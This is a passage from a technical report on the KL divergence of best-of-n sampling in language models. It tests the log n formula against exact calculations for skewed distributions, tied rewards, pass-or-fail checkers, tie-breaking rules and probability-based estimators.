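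Suppose a prompt calls for a long answer and H2 is 25 nats, so that two draws match about once in 72 billion attempts. At n = 1000, the formula gives 5.91 nats. The gap between this and the true KL divergence is at most 2 × 1000 × 999 × e^(−25), or about 0.00003 nats, which is negligible.

Long answers can easily reach such entropies. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) treats generation as a path down a branching tree, in which B plausible choices at each of N tokens lead to B^N effective responses. Even with B at only 1.3, a 100-token answer would have about 250 billion effective responses, a number whose natural logarithm is about 26.

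That count comes from Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty. H2 is never larger than Shannon entropy and can be much smaller. If a model refuses a request in the same words 10% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 100 billion answers, its Shannon entropy is about 23 nats. Two draws match at least 1% of the time, so H2 is at most 4.6 nats. At n = 64, the guarantee then limits the gap only to about 81 nats, which is no help when the formula itself gives 3.17 nats.

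Beirami and colleagues also give a simpler version for a base policy in which no response has probability above δ:

gap ≤ 2n(n−1)δ.

The simpler version follows from the theorem because Σ π_ref(y)² is at most δ × Σ π_ref(y), which is δ. It is easier to apply but can be much weaker. If one response has probability 0.001, all the others are extremely rare, and n = 10, the version with δ bounds the gap at 0.18 nats, while the version with H2 bounds it at about 0.0002.

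### Why the guarantee is loose

For 10 equally likely responses and n = 4, the true divergence is 0.629 nats and the formula gives 0.636, an error of about 1%. The theorem guarantees only that the gap is below 2.4 nats, almost four times the formula's value.

The proof starts from the gap identity in the previous section, where a response whose interval runs from a to b contributes g_n(a, b), the probability that it wins times the divergence inside its interval. Beirami and colleagues show that each contribution is at most 2n(n−1)(b−a)². Since b − a is the response's base probability, summing these bounds over all responses gives the theorem.

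To bound one contribution, they replace the divergence inside the interval, which is an average of a log ratio, with the largest value that the log ratio takes there. They then treat two cases:

1. If a is less than b/2, the largest log ratio is at most log n. The response wins with probability at most b^n, which is at most b², and b is less than 2(b−a). The contribution is therefore at most 4(b−a)² log n, which is below the required bound for every n of at least 2.
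2. If a is at least b/2, the largest log ratio is at most (n−1)(b−a)/b, and the response wins with probability at most n b^(n−1) (b−a). Multiplying the two gives n(n−1) b^(n−2) (b−a)². The factor b^(n−2) is at most 1, so the proof drops it.

Replacing the average with the maximum makes the bound much looser, because the positive and negative log ratios within a narrow interval nearly cancel in the average. Dropping b^(n−2) loosens it more when n is large. That factor is close to 1 at the top of the ranking but tiny lower down, where responses are almost never selected. Without it, a response in the middle of the ranking adds as much to the bound as an equally likely one at the top.

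### Equally likely responses

When L responses are equally likely and the intervals are narrow, we can estimate the gap directly. This estimate is our own calculation, not a result from Beirami and colleagues.

Each interval has length 1/L. Let m be its midpoint. The density of the winning quantile, n w^(n−1), is nearly a straight line across a short interval, so relative to its average there it is about

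1 + (n−1)(w−m)/m.

When a density differs only slightly from uniform, its KL divergence from uniform is about half the average squared deviation. The average of (w−m)² over an interval of length 1/L is 1/(12L²). The divergence inside the interval is therefore about

(n−1)² / (24 m² L²).

The next step is to average this over the winning quantile, which has density n m^(n−1). For n above 2 the result is

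gap ≈ (n−1)²/(24L²) × ∫ n m^(n−3) dm = n(n−1)² / (24(n−2)L²),

with m running from 0 to 1. For large n this is very close to (n/L)²/24. With n = 4 and L = 10, the full expression gives 0.0075 nats, which matches the true gap to the digits shown, and the shorter one gives 0.0067.

The gap is therefore small whenever n/L is small, whereas the guarantee is informative only when n²/L is small. The two conditions are far apart for 1,000 equally likely responses:

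| n | Formula, in nats | True KL divergence | Gap | Guaranteed maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.403 | 0.000004 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0.0004 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 5.868 | 0.041 | 1,998 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 6.907 | 1.303 | 199,980 |

Beirami and colleagues say the formula is accurate because the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. At n = 100 in the table, we expect about five matching pairs among the draws, yet the formula is still accurate to within 0.0004 nats. Most repeats are of losing responses and don't affect the output. The formula fails when the winning response is likely to appear several times among the draws, as in the fair coin example.

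Beirami and colleagues also tested uniform distributions over L = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 responses and found that the true divergence levels off around n = L. In describing these tests, they say their bound with δ shows that the formula is accurate when n/L is small. The bound shows this only under the stricter condition that n²/L is small.

A small change to their proof removes the difference, even when responses are not equally likely. Keeping the factor b^(n−2) and replacing only one factor of (b−a) with δ makes the contributions in the second case add up to about n(n−1)δ × ∫ v^(n−2) dv = nδ. Responses in the first case all lie in the bottom 2δ of the ranking and are almost never selected. So the gap is small whenever nδ is small. This argument, too, is this report's own calculation.

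Gui and colleagues defend the formula differently. They compare the distribution function of the reward quantile, which is a staircase for a real model, with the straight line of the continuous case. The area between the two is half of Σ π_ref(y)², and they conclude that the divergence is almost equal to the formula because every response is so improbable. But this area doesn't depend on n. For the 1,000 responses in the table, it is always 0.0005, while the gap between the formula and the divergence grows with n from a few millionths of a nat to 1.3 nats. Their argument is sound for a fixed n and sufficiently rare responses, but it doesn't show how large n can be before the formula becomes inaccurate.

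### A likely best response

The formula overstates the KL divergence most when the highest-reward response is also likely under the base policy. Let ε∞, the top-response probability, be the base policy's probability of that response. As n grows, best-of-n sampling returns that response almost every time, so further draws have almost no effect.

Theorem 3.6 turns this into a lower bound on the gap by keeping only the best response's term in the gap identity. Writing q for (1 − ε∞)^n, the probability that the best response never appears among the n draws, the bound is

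gap ≥ (1 − q) × [ log( nε∞ / (1 − q) ) − (n−1)/n ] − (n−1) q log(1 − ε∞).

Once nε∞ is large, q is practically zero and the right-hand side becomes log(nε∞) − (n−1)/n. The gap therefore grows without limit, like log(nε∞). If the best response has probability 0.01, the lower bound on the gap is 0.0001 nats at n = 16 and 1.30 nats at n = 1000.

For the model with the stock refusal, the gap depends heavily on how the reward function ranks the refusal. If the refusal ranks highest, ε∞ is 0.1, and at n = 64 the gap is at least 0.88 nats, compared with the formula's value of 3.17 nats. If it ranks lowest, it is selected only when all 64 draws are refusals, and its contribution to the gap is negligible. H2 doesn't involve the reward, so any bound based on H2 alone is the same in both cases.

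### The ceiling log(1/ε∞)

A simple argument puts a ceiling on the divergence itself. The ratio of a response's two probabilities is

π^(n)(y) / π_ref(y) = (b^n − a^n) / (b − a),

which is the average slope of the curve v^n between a and b. The curve gets steeper as v approaches 1, so the average slope is greatest over the last interval, the one that belongs to the best response. Every response, however rare, therefore satisfies

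π^(n)(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ (1 − (1 − ε∞)^n) / ε∞ ≤ 1/ε∞.

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, and so

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ log(1/ε∞).

For the 1,000 equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 1000, or 6.91 nats. The true divergence is 1.04 nats below this ceiling at n = 1000 but only 0.04 nats below it at n = 5000, so most of the levelling off happens between L and 5L draws.

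The ceiling also gives a shorter way to show that the gap grows with n. The gap is at least the formula minus log(1/ε∞), which equals log(nε∞) − (n−1)/n. The formula exceeds the ceiling once n is greater than roughly e/ε∞, or about 270 draws when the best response has probability 0.01.

When answers are short, the formula can overstate the KL divergence even at small n. Suppose a question has a one-word answer that the model gives with probability 0.9 and the reward function ranks highest. The KL divergence is then at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, for any n. The formula gives 0.193 nats at n = 2 and 1.84 at n = 16, which is more than 17 times the largest possible value.

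Now suppose the common answer is wrong and the reward function prefers the only other answer, which has probability 0.1. The ceiling rises to log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the true divergence at n = 16 is 1.42. Reversing a ranking doesn't change the divergence under the continuous assumption, but here it increases it more than thirteenfold. Phan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test with eight possible outputs and soft best-of-n, a variant that picks randomly among the draws but favours higher rewards. The shift was small when the high-reward outputs were already likely and larger when they were rare.

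### Uneven distributions

The ceiling depends on a single response, the best one, which may not be among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues constructed two distributions to show what can happen before that response is drawn.

The first has five responses. The best has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. The second has 200 responses, of which the best three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, from best to third best. The other 197 share the remainder equally. Computing the true divergence for both with the exact expression for π^(n) gives:

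| n | Formula, in nats | True KL, five responses | True KL, 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.41 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.82 | 4.57 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.67 | 7.03 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 9.21 | 9.16 |

In the five-response model, a hundred draws nearly always include the second-best response and seldom include the best. The output is therefore almost always the second-best response, which has a base probability of about 1/4, so the divergence settles near log 4, or 1.39 nats. It stays low until n approaches 10,000, when the best response starts to appear among the draws, and then rises towards its limit of log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

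In the 200-response model, the divergence rises in more steps. Its growth slows near log 10, while best-of-n is selecting the third-best response, then picks up around n = 1,000 as the second-best starts to appear, and again around n = 100,000 when the best does. The divergence cannot exceed log 100,000, or 11.51 nats.

Neither bound on the gap is very useful in the middle of these curves. For five responses and n = 100, the true gap is 2.21 nats, but the upper bound is almost 5,000 nats. The lower bound is less than a millionth of a nat, because it includes only the best response and leaves out the second-best, which causes nearly all of the gap. The ceiling of 9.21 nats doesn't help either, because the formula already gives a lower value.

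The gap can shrink as n grows. In the five-response model, it rises to 4.09 nats at n = 1,000, then falls to 1.30 at n = 100,000 as the rare best response adds much of the missing divergence. After that, it grows again without limit. The formula's accuracy at one value of n therefore doesn't establish its accuracy at a larger one.

Both distributions are deliberately extreme, and Beirami and colleagues call them cherry-picked. Similar distributions could arise on a hard problem where the model usually makes one of a few common mistakes and rarely finds the right answer. In such a case, the gap depends on the probability of the selected response, so Beirami and colleagues restate their results in their conclusion in terms of n times that response's base probability. The gap is small when this product is far below 1 and may be large when it is far above 1.

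### Averages over mixed prompts

The formula gives every prompt in an evaluation the same value, even though evaluations often mix questions that have one short answer with requests that have many good answers.

Beirami and colleagues tested both kinds on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with four prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The prompts included "What is the capital of France?" and "Give three tips for staying healthy." For the prompts whose answers varied little, such as the one about France, the formula already overstated the KL divergence at about n = 20.

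One reward in this experiment was the model's own log-probability for the response. The most likely response therefore gets the highest reward, so ε∞ is as large as it can be for the prompt, which is the worst case for the formula. Beirami and colleagues report similar trends when the reward favours shorter responses. The experiment used only four hand-picked prompts, so it can show that the problem occurs with a real model, but not how common it is.

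Its effect on an average is easy to work out for a simple mixture. Suppose that half of the prompts are factual questions like the one above, with a best answer of probability 0.9, and that the other half are so open-ended that the formula is exact:

| n | Factual prompts, in nats | Open-ended prompts | True average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.105 | 1.835 | 0.970 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.105 | 3.174 | 1.640 | 3.174 |
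| 1000 | 0.105 | 5.909 | 3.007 | 5.909 |

The formula overstates the average divergence by nearly a factor of two. Adding more factual questions to the set would lower the true average further without changing the formula's value. Two sets of prompts can therefore have quite different average divergences with the same model, reward function and n.

Suppose someone wants to keep the average divergence of this mixture below 1 nat. The formula allows n up to 6, but the true average stays below 1 nat up to n = 17. At n = 17, each open-ended prompt still has a divergence of 1.89 nats from the base policy, and the average is lower only because of the factual questions. If the limit is meant to hold for every prompt, n can be at most 6, as the formula gives.

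Correcting the average also requires a separate ε∞ for each prompt, because averaging the probabilities first can give an answer that is too low. In this mixture the mean of ε∞ is about 0.45, because the best response to an open-ended prompt has a probability of practically zero. A probability of 0.45 gives a ceiling of 0.80 nats, which is below the true average of 0.970 at n = 16. Taking the logarithm for each prompt before averaging avoids this mistake, but the open-ended prompts then have enormous ceilings. The log n formula is the tighter bound for those prompts, so a sound upper bound on the average uses the smaller of the two values for each prompt.

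## Tied rewards and pass-or-fail checkers

Many reward functions give the same score to large numbers of different responses. Unit tests give every passing program the same score, and a math answer checker tests only the final result. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that rewards in reasoning tasks are often binary. Language model judges also produce many ties, even on a fine scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The scores took only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of comparable answers to the same prompt tied.

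The accuracy guarantees in the previous section don't cover tied rewards, because they assume that each response has a unique reward. Suppose 30% of a model's programs for some task pass the tests, no single program has a probability above one in a billion, and the sampler picks at random among the programs that pass. At n = 1000, the guarantee for rare responses would limit the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence to 0.002 nats. But the formula gives 5.91 nats, and the true KL divergence is 1.20 nats.

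### Grouping responses by reward

When draws tie for the top reward, the divergence also depends on how the sampler chooses among them. The simplest rule is to pick one at random.

All responses with the same reward share the same F and F⁻, and g = F − F⁻ is the probability that a base draw gets exactly that reward. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives the best-of-n policy under random tie-breaking as follows:

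1. Fix one draw with this reward. Among the other n−1 draws, exactly j tie with it and the rest score lower with probability C(n−1, j) × g^j × (F⁻)^(n−1−j), where C(n−1, j) counts the ways to choose the j tied draws.
2. The fixed draw then wins a random choice among j+1 candidates, which has probability 1/(j+1).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over j gives (F^n − (F⁻)^n) / (n g).
4. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the ratio of the two policies is n times this:

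π^(n)(y) / π_ref(y) = (F^n − (F⁻)^n) / (F − F⁻).

The ratio is the same for every response with the same reward. If one program makes up 2% of the base policy's passing programs, it also makes up 2% of the passing programs that best-of-n sampling returns. Selection changes only the probabilities of the groups, so the KL divergence is a sum over reward values:

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = Σ (F^n − (F⁻)^n) × log( (F^n − (F⁻)^n) / g ).

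Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the same step for reinforcement learning, where the optimal policy also reweights responses by their reward alone.

The log n formula is still an upper bound, because Mroueh's version of the theorem allows ties. The other results for unique rewards also hold if all responses with the same reward are treated as one response. The top-response probability ε∞ then becomes the probability of the highest reward, and H2 measures how often two draws get the same reward. A response with a probability of one in a billion can belong to a group of equal-reward responses with a total probability of 0.3, so an estimate based on the returned response's own probability can be far too high.

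### The pass rate determines the divergence

Suppose a checker passes a base draw with probability p. Best-of-n sampling returns a pass unless all n draws fail, so its pass rate is

q = 1 − (1−p)^n.

With only two groups, the sum over rewards becomes the binary divergence between q and p:

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

Beirami and colleagues' fair coin is the case p = 1/2. As n grows, q approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p). The limiting policy is the base policy restricted to passing responses, which is also what a sampler produces if it keeps drawing until a response passes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this policy is the closest to the base policy in KL divergence among all policies that always pass.

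The values below are consequences of the published ratio, not results that any of these papers reports:

| Pass rate p | Best-of-16 returns a pass | KL at n = 16, in nats | KL at n = 64 | KL at n = 1000 | Limit log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.42 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.27 | 1.50 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
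| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 3.71 | 6.91 |
| Log n formula | | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | |

The formula overstates the divergence at both ends of the table. When passes are common, a few draws are enough to find one, and further draws only add passes with the same reward. When passes are rare, most batches contain none (85% at p = 0.01 and n = 16), and the sampler then returns an ordinary failure, as the base policy usually does.

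The gap identity gives the size of the second effect. The failures occupy the interval from 0 to 1−p, and the divergence hidden inside an interval that starts at 0 is always log n − (n−1)/n. They therefore contribute (1−p)^n times the formula's value to the gap, which leaves

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ q × ( log n − (n−1)/n ).

This bound is almost exact when passes are rare, exceeding the true divergence by less than 0.0002 nats at p = 0.01 and n = 16. The bound log(1/p) is better when passes are common. At n = 16, the divergence peaks at about 1.50 nats for a pass rate near 15%, so the formula is at least 22% too high at every pass rate.

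The formula can be much further off for an average over a benchmark. If half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.01, the average divergence at n = 16 is 0.19 nats, about a tenth of the formula's value. As with ε∞, averaging the pass rates before computing the divergence gives the wrong answer, here 0.79 nats.

### Reaching a pass rate at the lowest divergence

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study best-of-n sampling as a way to collect training examples for mathematical reasoning. They apply the data-processing inequality to the map from a response to its correctness to show that if a policy answers correctly with probability η, its KL divergence from the base policy is at least the binary KL divergence between η and the base policy's success rate.

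The same argument applies to a checker's verdicts. Best-of-n sampling meets the bound exactly in this case, because it doesn't change the proportions among passing responses or among failing ones. No other method can reach the same pass rate on that prompt with less divergence. The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also preserves these proportions, so the two policies are identical when their pass rates are equal. With unique rewards, they match only for a special distribution of rewards.

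Rao and colleagues conclude that the shift required in training grows like log N. This is consistent with the divergence leveling off at log(1/p) for any fixed problem, because they consider problems first solved on the Nth attempt and assign them a pass rate of 1/N, so a larger N means a harder problem. For a problem with p = 1/n, best-of-n sampling finds a pass about 63% of the time when n is large, and its divergence is about 63% of the formula's value.

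The relevant pass rate is the share of responses the checker accepts, whether or not they are correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker also accepts 5% of wrong solutions, the pass rate is 0.0595, and 83% of the passing responses are wrong. At n = 16 the divergence is 1.13 nats, compared with 0.27 for a perfect checker. False passes are common in practice. When Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck accepted solutions, 28% were wrong on problems that took two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, and 49% on problems that took five to eight.

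### Scores with several levels

With more levels, the calculation has one term for each score. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, the base policy earns each grade with the probability shown, and n = 16:

| Score | Base probability g | F | Best-of-16 probability | Contribution to KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | practically 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.000000004 | 0.000 |
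| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.437 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.560 | 1.352 |

The total is 1.58 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. At n = 1000 the sampler almost always finds a 5, and the divergence levels off at log 20, or 3.00 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

Merging grades cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. If the judge reported only whether an answer deserved a 5, the divergence would fall to 1.01 nats. If it reported only whether an answer deserved at least a 4, the pass rate would be 0.3 and the divergence would be 1.18 nats.

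Most of the formula's error comes from ties at the top of the scale and is hard to see when n is small. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* computes exact best-of-n divergences on pools of existing texts with human ratings, treating each pool as the base policy. At n = 2, the median divergence in every setting lies between 0.166 and 0.193 nats, close to the formula's 0.193. The divergence falls below 0.10 in only four cases, all from a collection of machine-written summaries in which 85–89% of the items share the top score. In those cases, it could not exceed about 0.16 nats for any n.

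Landesberg reports even more ties at the top, with the highest-scoring of four answers tying with at least one other in 99% of cases. The four answers came from different models and system prompts, so the study doesn't give the divergence of best-of-4 sampling from a single base policy. A simple example shows how much frequent ties could matter. If there are only two possible scores, with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21, 67% of pairs tie. The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for best-of-4 sampling, but the actual divergence is 0.22 nats if the more common score is the higher one and 0.38 nats if it is the lower one.

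Coarse scores also make selection less useful. Landesberg asked the same judge to compare answers in pairs instead of grading them separately, which cut ties from 60% to 4%. Choosing the better of two answers then captured 61% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice, up from 21%. For two draws from one model, fewer ties should also bring the divergence closer to the formula's value, so the divergence under coarse scoring is low partly because selection has little effect.

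### Rules for breaking ties

A sampler that keeps the shortest of the tied responses ranks responses by reward and then by length. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, that any strict ordering can break ties in reward. The exact expression for unique rewards then applies to the combined ordering.

Breaking ties by length can't give a lower divergence than breaking them at random, because ignoring length merges the finer scores back into the coarser ones, and merging scores can't increase the divergence. If every response is rare and the combined ordering leaves no ties, the divergence almost exactly equals log n − (n−1)/n, whatever the pass rate. Real responses often have the same length, so breaking ties by length alone would usually give a divergence between the random-choice value and the formula's.

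Applying the rule only to passes or only to failures shows where the increase comes from. With n = 16, and assuming that length separates all responses, the gap identity gives:

| How the sampler breaks ties | KL at p = 0.3, in nats | KL at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Shortest pass, random failure | 1.83 | 0.27 |
| Random pass, shortest failure | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| Shortest in both groups | 1.84 | 1.84 |

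At a pass rate of 0.01, the tie-breaking rule has almost all of its effect when every answer fails. This happens in 85% of batches, and the sampler then returns the shortest of 16 wrong answers. The preference for short answers, which was meant only to settle ties, therefore accounts for most of the divergence. Returning a random failure, or no answer, would avoid this.

Keeping the most likely of the tied responses has a smaller effect when that response is common. Suppose 30% of draws pass, one stock solution that passes accounts for 20% of all draws, and every other response is rare. At n = 16, this rule returns the stock solution 97% of the time, and the divergence is 1.49 nats. Choosing at random among the passing responses gives 1.18 nats. As n grows, the divergence approaches log(1/0.2) = 1.61 under the first rule and log(1/0.3) = 1.20 under the second.

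Small coding details can decide which calculation applies. Adding a tiny random number to each score is equivalent to choosing at random among tied draws, so the divergence stays at the lower value. Adding a tiny number computed from the text, such as a hash, puts tied responses in a fixed order, which raises the divergence towards the formula's value even though the order is meaningless. Removing duplicates before choosing at random also changes the result, because a response that appeared five times among the passing draws then has the same chance of being chosen as one that appeared once.

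## Estimating the divergence from the chosen response's probability

The exact KL divergence depends on how all the possible responses rank, and a real language model has too many to list. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and the base policy's probability of the response that best-of-n sampling returned. The model already computes this probability as it generates the text.

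### The procedure

For a single prompt, the estimator works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest reward.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of its tokens to get ε, the base policy's probability of that response.
3. Compute d_n(ε) from the expression below.
4. Repeat this for M independent runs and average the results.

Averaging again over prompts gives a figure for a whole evaluation. With q = (1−ε)^n, the expression is

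d_n(ε) = q × [ log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1−q) × log( (1−q)/ε ).

This is the exact divergence for a hypothetical model in which the returned response is the best one and all the others are so rare that their rewards vary continuously. The returned response then occupies the quantiles from 1−ε to 1. All n draws fall below that interval with probability q, and the expression in square brackets is the average log ratio in that case. It comes from the same integral as the log n formula, but with an upper limit of 1−ε instead of 1. With probability 1−q, at least one draw lands in the top interval and best-of-n sampling returns the top response. The probability of that response has risen from ε to 1−q, so the log ratio is log((1−q)/ε).

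In the fair coin example with n = 4, nearly every run returns 1, which has ε = 0.5. Then q is 1/16, and

d_4(0.5) = 0.0625 × (−1.443) + 0.9375 × 0.629 = 0.499 nats.

The true divergence is 0.459 and the log n formula gives 0.636. The estimator is 0.040 nats too high because it treats the lower half of the quantiles as a continuum of responses, although they all give the single output 0. A run that returns 0 gives the same estimate, since both outputs have probability 0.5.

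If the sampler runs at a reduced temperature, ε must be the response's probability at that temperature. Long responses can have ε below about 10^−16, where 1−ε rounds to 1 in double-precision arithmetic and a direct implementation takes the logarithm of zero. For such small ε and any practical n, d_n equals the log n formula to many decimal places, so the code can return the formula's value instead.

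### A simpler estimator

Before introducing d_n, Beirami and colleagues derive a shorter expression,

log( (1 − (1−ε)^n) / ε ).

This is the log ratio that a response of probability ε would have if it ranked highest. Any response with the same probability but a lower rank has a smaller ratio, so the average of this expression over runs is at least the true KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove this as Lemma 4.1.

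The simpler estimator is poor when responses are rare. If nε is far below 1, then 1 − (1−ε)^n is close to nε and the expression is close to log n. It gives every winner the ratio n and so leaves out the deduction of (n−1)/n. For n = 64, where the log n formula gives 3.17 nats, the two estimators compare as follows:

| Base probability ε of the returned response | Simpler estimator, in nats | d_64(ε), in nats |
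|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 0.001 | 4.13 | 3.17 |
| 0.01 | 3.86 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When nε is well above 1, both estimators are close to log(1/ε). For smaller nε, only d_n reduces to the log n formula. For the fair coin at n = 4, the simpler estimator gives 0.629 nats, barely less than the formula's value.

The simpler estimator can also be less accurate than the formula. In the earlier model with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and n = 4, the true divergence is 0.445 nats. The simpler estimator averages 0.747 nats over runs, the formula gives 0.636 and d_n averages 0.494.

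### Proven bounds and a conjecture

Corollary 4.2 of Beirami and colleagues concerns the top-response probability ε∞, not the probability of whichever response a run returns. It states that

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ d_n(ε∞).

This is Theorem 3.6 in another form, since subtracting that theorem's lower bound on the gap from the log n formula leaves d_n(ε∞).

The bound is very accurate when the best response is likely to be among the draws. All its error comes from the responses below the best one, and by the gap identity the error is at most (1−ε∞)^n × (log n − (n−1)/n). The error equals this maximum for the fair coin, because only one response lies below the best. If the best response has probability 0.2 and n = 20, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 0.024 nats.

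In practice ε∞ is usually unknown, since the best response may never have appeared. Beirami and colleagues therefore substitute the probability of the response each run returns. They prove in Lemma 4.5 that the resulting estimate always lies between 0 and log n − (n−1)/n, the formula it replaces.

A single run can give a value below the true divergence. In the three-response model, 65% of runs return the middle response, which gives d_4(0.6) = 0.418 nats, below the true divergence of 0.445. Any guarantee must therefore be about the average over runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 4.4) that this average is never below the true divergence. They offer no proof, but report that the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical trials.

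Later papers, including those by Balasundaram and Rameshwar and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), draw on the same work for its upper bound of log n − (n−1)/n. Nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample. However, it follows from the gap identity in a few steps. These steps are not in the paper and have had no outside review, but they are short enough to check:

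1. The true divergence is the log n formula minus an average, over returned responses, of the divergence hidden inside each response's interval. The average of d_n is the log n formula minus a similar average, in which the hidden divergence of the interval from 1−ε to 1 is multiplied by 1−q. It is enough to show that the hidden divergence is at least as large as this product for every response.
2. Let a response's interval run from a to b. Stretching the interval by a constant factor doesn't change its hidden divergence, because the density n w^(n−1) keeps its shape. We can therefore stretch it until its upper end is at 1. Its width becomes ε/b, which is at least ε.
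3. Among intervals that end at 1, a wider one has more hidden divergence. Let u be the fraction of the way across an interval that starts at a. The density is then proportional to (1 + ku)^(n−1), where k is the width divided by a. Raising k moves probability towards high u, where the density was already highest, and this increases its divergence from uniform.
4. The response's own hidden divergence is therefore at least that of the interval from 1−ε to 1. Multiplying the latter by 1−q can only make it smaller, which proves the inequality.

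The multiplication by 1−q in the last step is unnecessary, and leaving it out gives a slightly better estimator:

log( (1−q)/ε ) + (n−1) × q log(1−ε) / (1−q).

Its average is still an upper bound by the same argument. For the fair coin at n = 4, it gives 0.490 nats, compared with 0.499 from d_n. For 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, it gives 5.868, which matches the true divergence to three decimals. For the same case, d_n gives 5.883 and the log n formula gives 5.909. The improvement is small, and nobody has tested this version on a language model.

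### How many runs are needed

The estimate depends on ε, which can vary from run to run. If all responses are equally likely, the estimate doesn't vary, and one run is enough. Otherwise, the variation can be large.

Beirami and colleagues observe that the standard deviation of a single estimate is at most log n, since the estimate lies between zero and the log n formula. They then state that averaging over a number of runs M proportional to log n × log(1/δ) guarantees a standard deviation below δ. This is a mistake. Averaging M independent values divides the standard deviation by √M, so their argument requires

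M ≥ (log n / δ)².

For n = 1000 and δ = 0.1 nats, that is about 4,800 runs, whereas log n × log(1/δ) is only 16. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required number of runs by 100 but only doubles log n × log(1/δ). A dependence on log(1/δ) would be right if δ were the probability of missing the mean by more than some fixed amount.

The requirement of 4,800 runs can be reduced to about 870, because a quantity confined to an interval has a standard deviation of at most half the interval's length, here 2.95 nats. That is still 870,000 responses for one prompt, but it is a worst case, and an average over many prompts needs far fewer runs for each. With 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and one run per prompt, the standard error of the overall average is at most 0.093 nats, including the variation between prompts.

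A small number of runs can mislead, as in the five-response model, whose best response has probability 0.0001. At n = 1000, about 90% of runs return the second-best response and give an estimate of 1.39 nats, while the others return the best response and give 5.91. The mean is 1.82, very close to the true divergence. With only ten runs, however, there is a 37% chance that none returns the best response. All ten estimates are then 1.39, so the measured standard error is zero. About 180 runs would reduce the actual standard error to 0.1 nats.

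Beirami and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping, or resampling from the M × n responses already drawn, could assess the variance better. It wouldn't help in the ten-run case, because a response missing from every batch is also missing from every resample.

The same pool of responses can reduce the noise in the estimate itself. One can sort all N = M × n responses by reward and average over every possible batch of n, rather than only the M batches that were drawn. The response in position i from the bottom is the highest-reward response in a random batch with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) counts the ways to choose n responses from N. This is Rao–Blackwellization, a standard way to reduce variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given the data. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the technique to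 the divergence between two language models. Best-of-n sampling needs a different version because no network outputs the probabilities of the best-of-n policy.

More runs reduce the noise but not the bias. For the fair coin at n = 4, the estimate stays 0.040 nats too high after any number of runs.

### Tests on Gemma 2 9B

In their experiment with Gemma 2 9B, Beirami and colleagues also compared the estimator with the log n formula. They sampled at temperature 1 and used the response's log-probability as the reward. Besides the prompts about France and staying healthy, they asked the model to turn a sentence about rain into a yes-or-no question and to describe what a computer motherboard does.

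On the two prompts with a likely top response, Beirami and colleagues report that the estimator was considerably better than the log n formula and very close to the bound d_n(ε∞). This comparison is possible because the reward is the log-probability, so the highest-reward response is also the most probable one, and no sampled response can have a probability above ε∞. They used 100 samples to bound ε∞. Since d_n falls as ε rises, an underestimate of ε∞ still gives a valid upper bound on the divergence.

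This shortcut is unsafe with other rewards. In the five-response model, 100 samples would usually miss the best response. Using the second-best response's probability of 0.25 instead would give a supposed upper bound of 1.39 nats at n = 10,000, but the true divergence is 5.67 nats.

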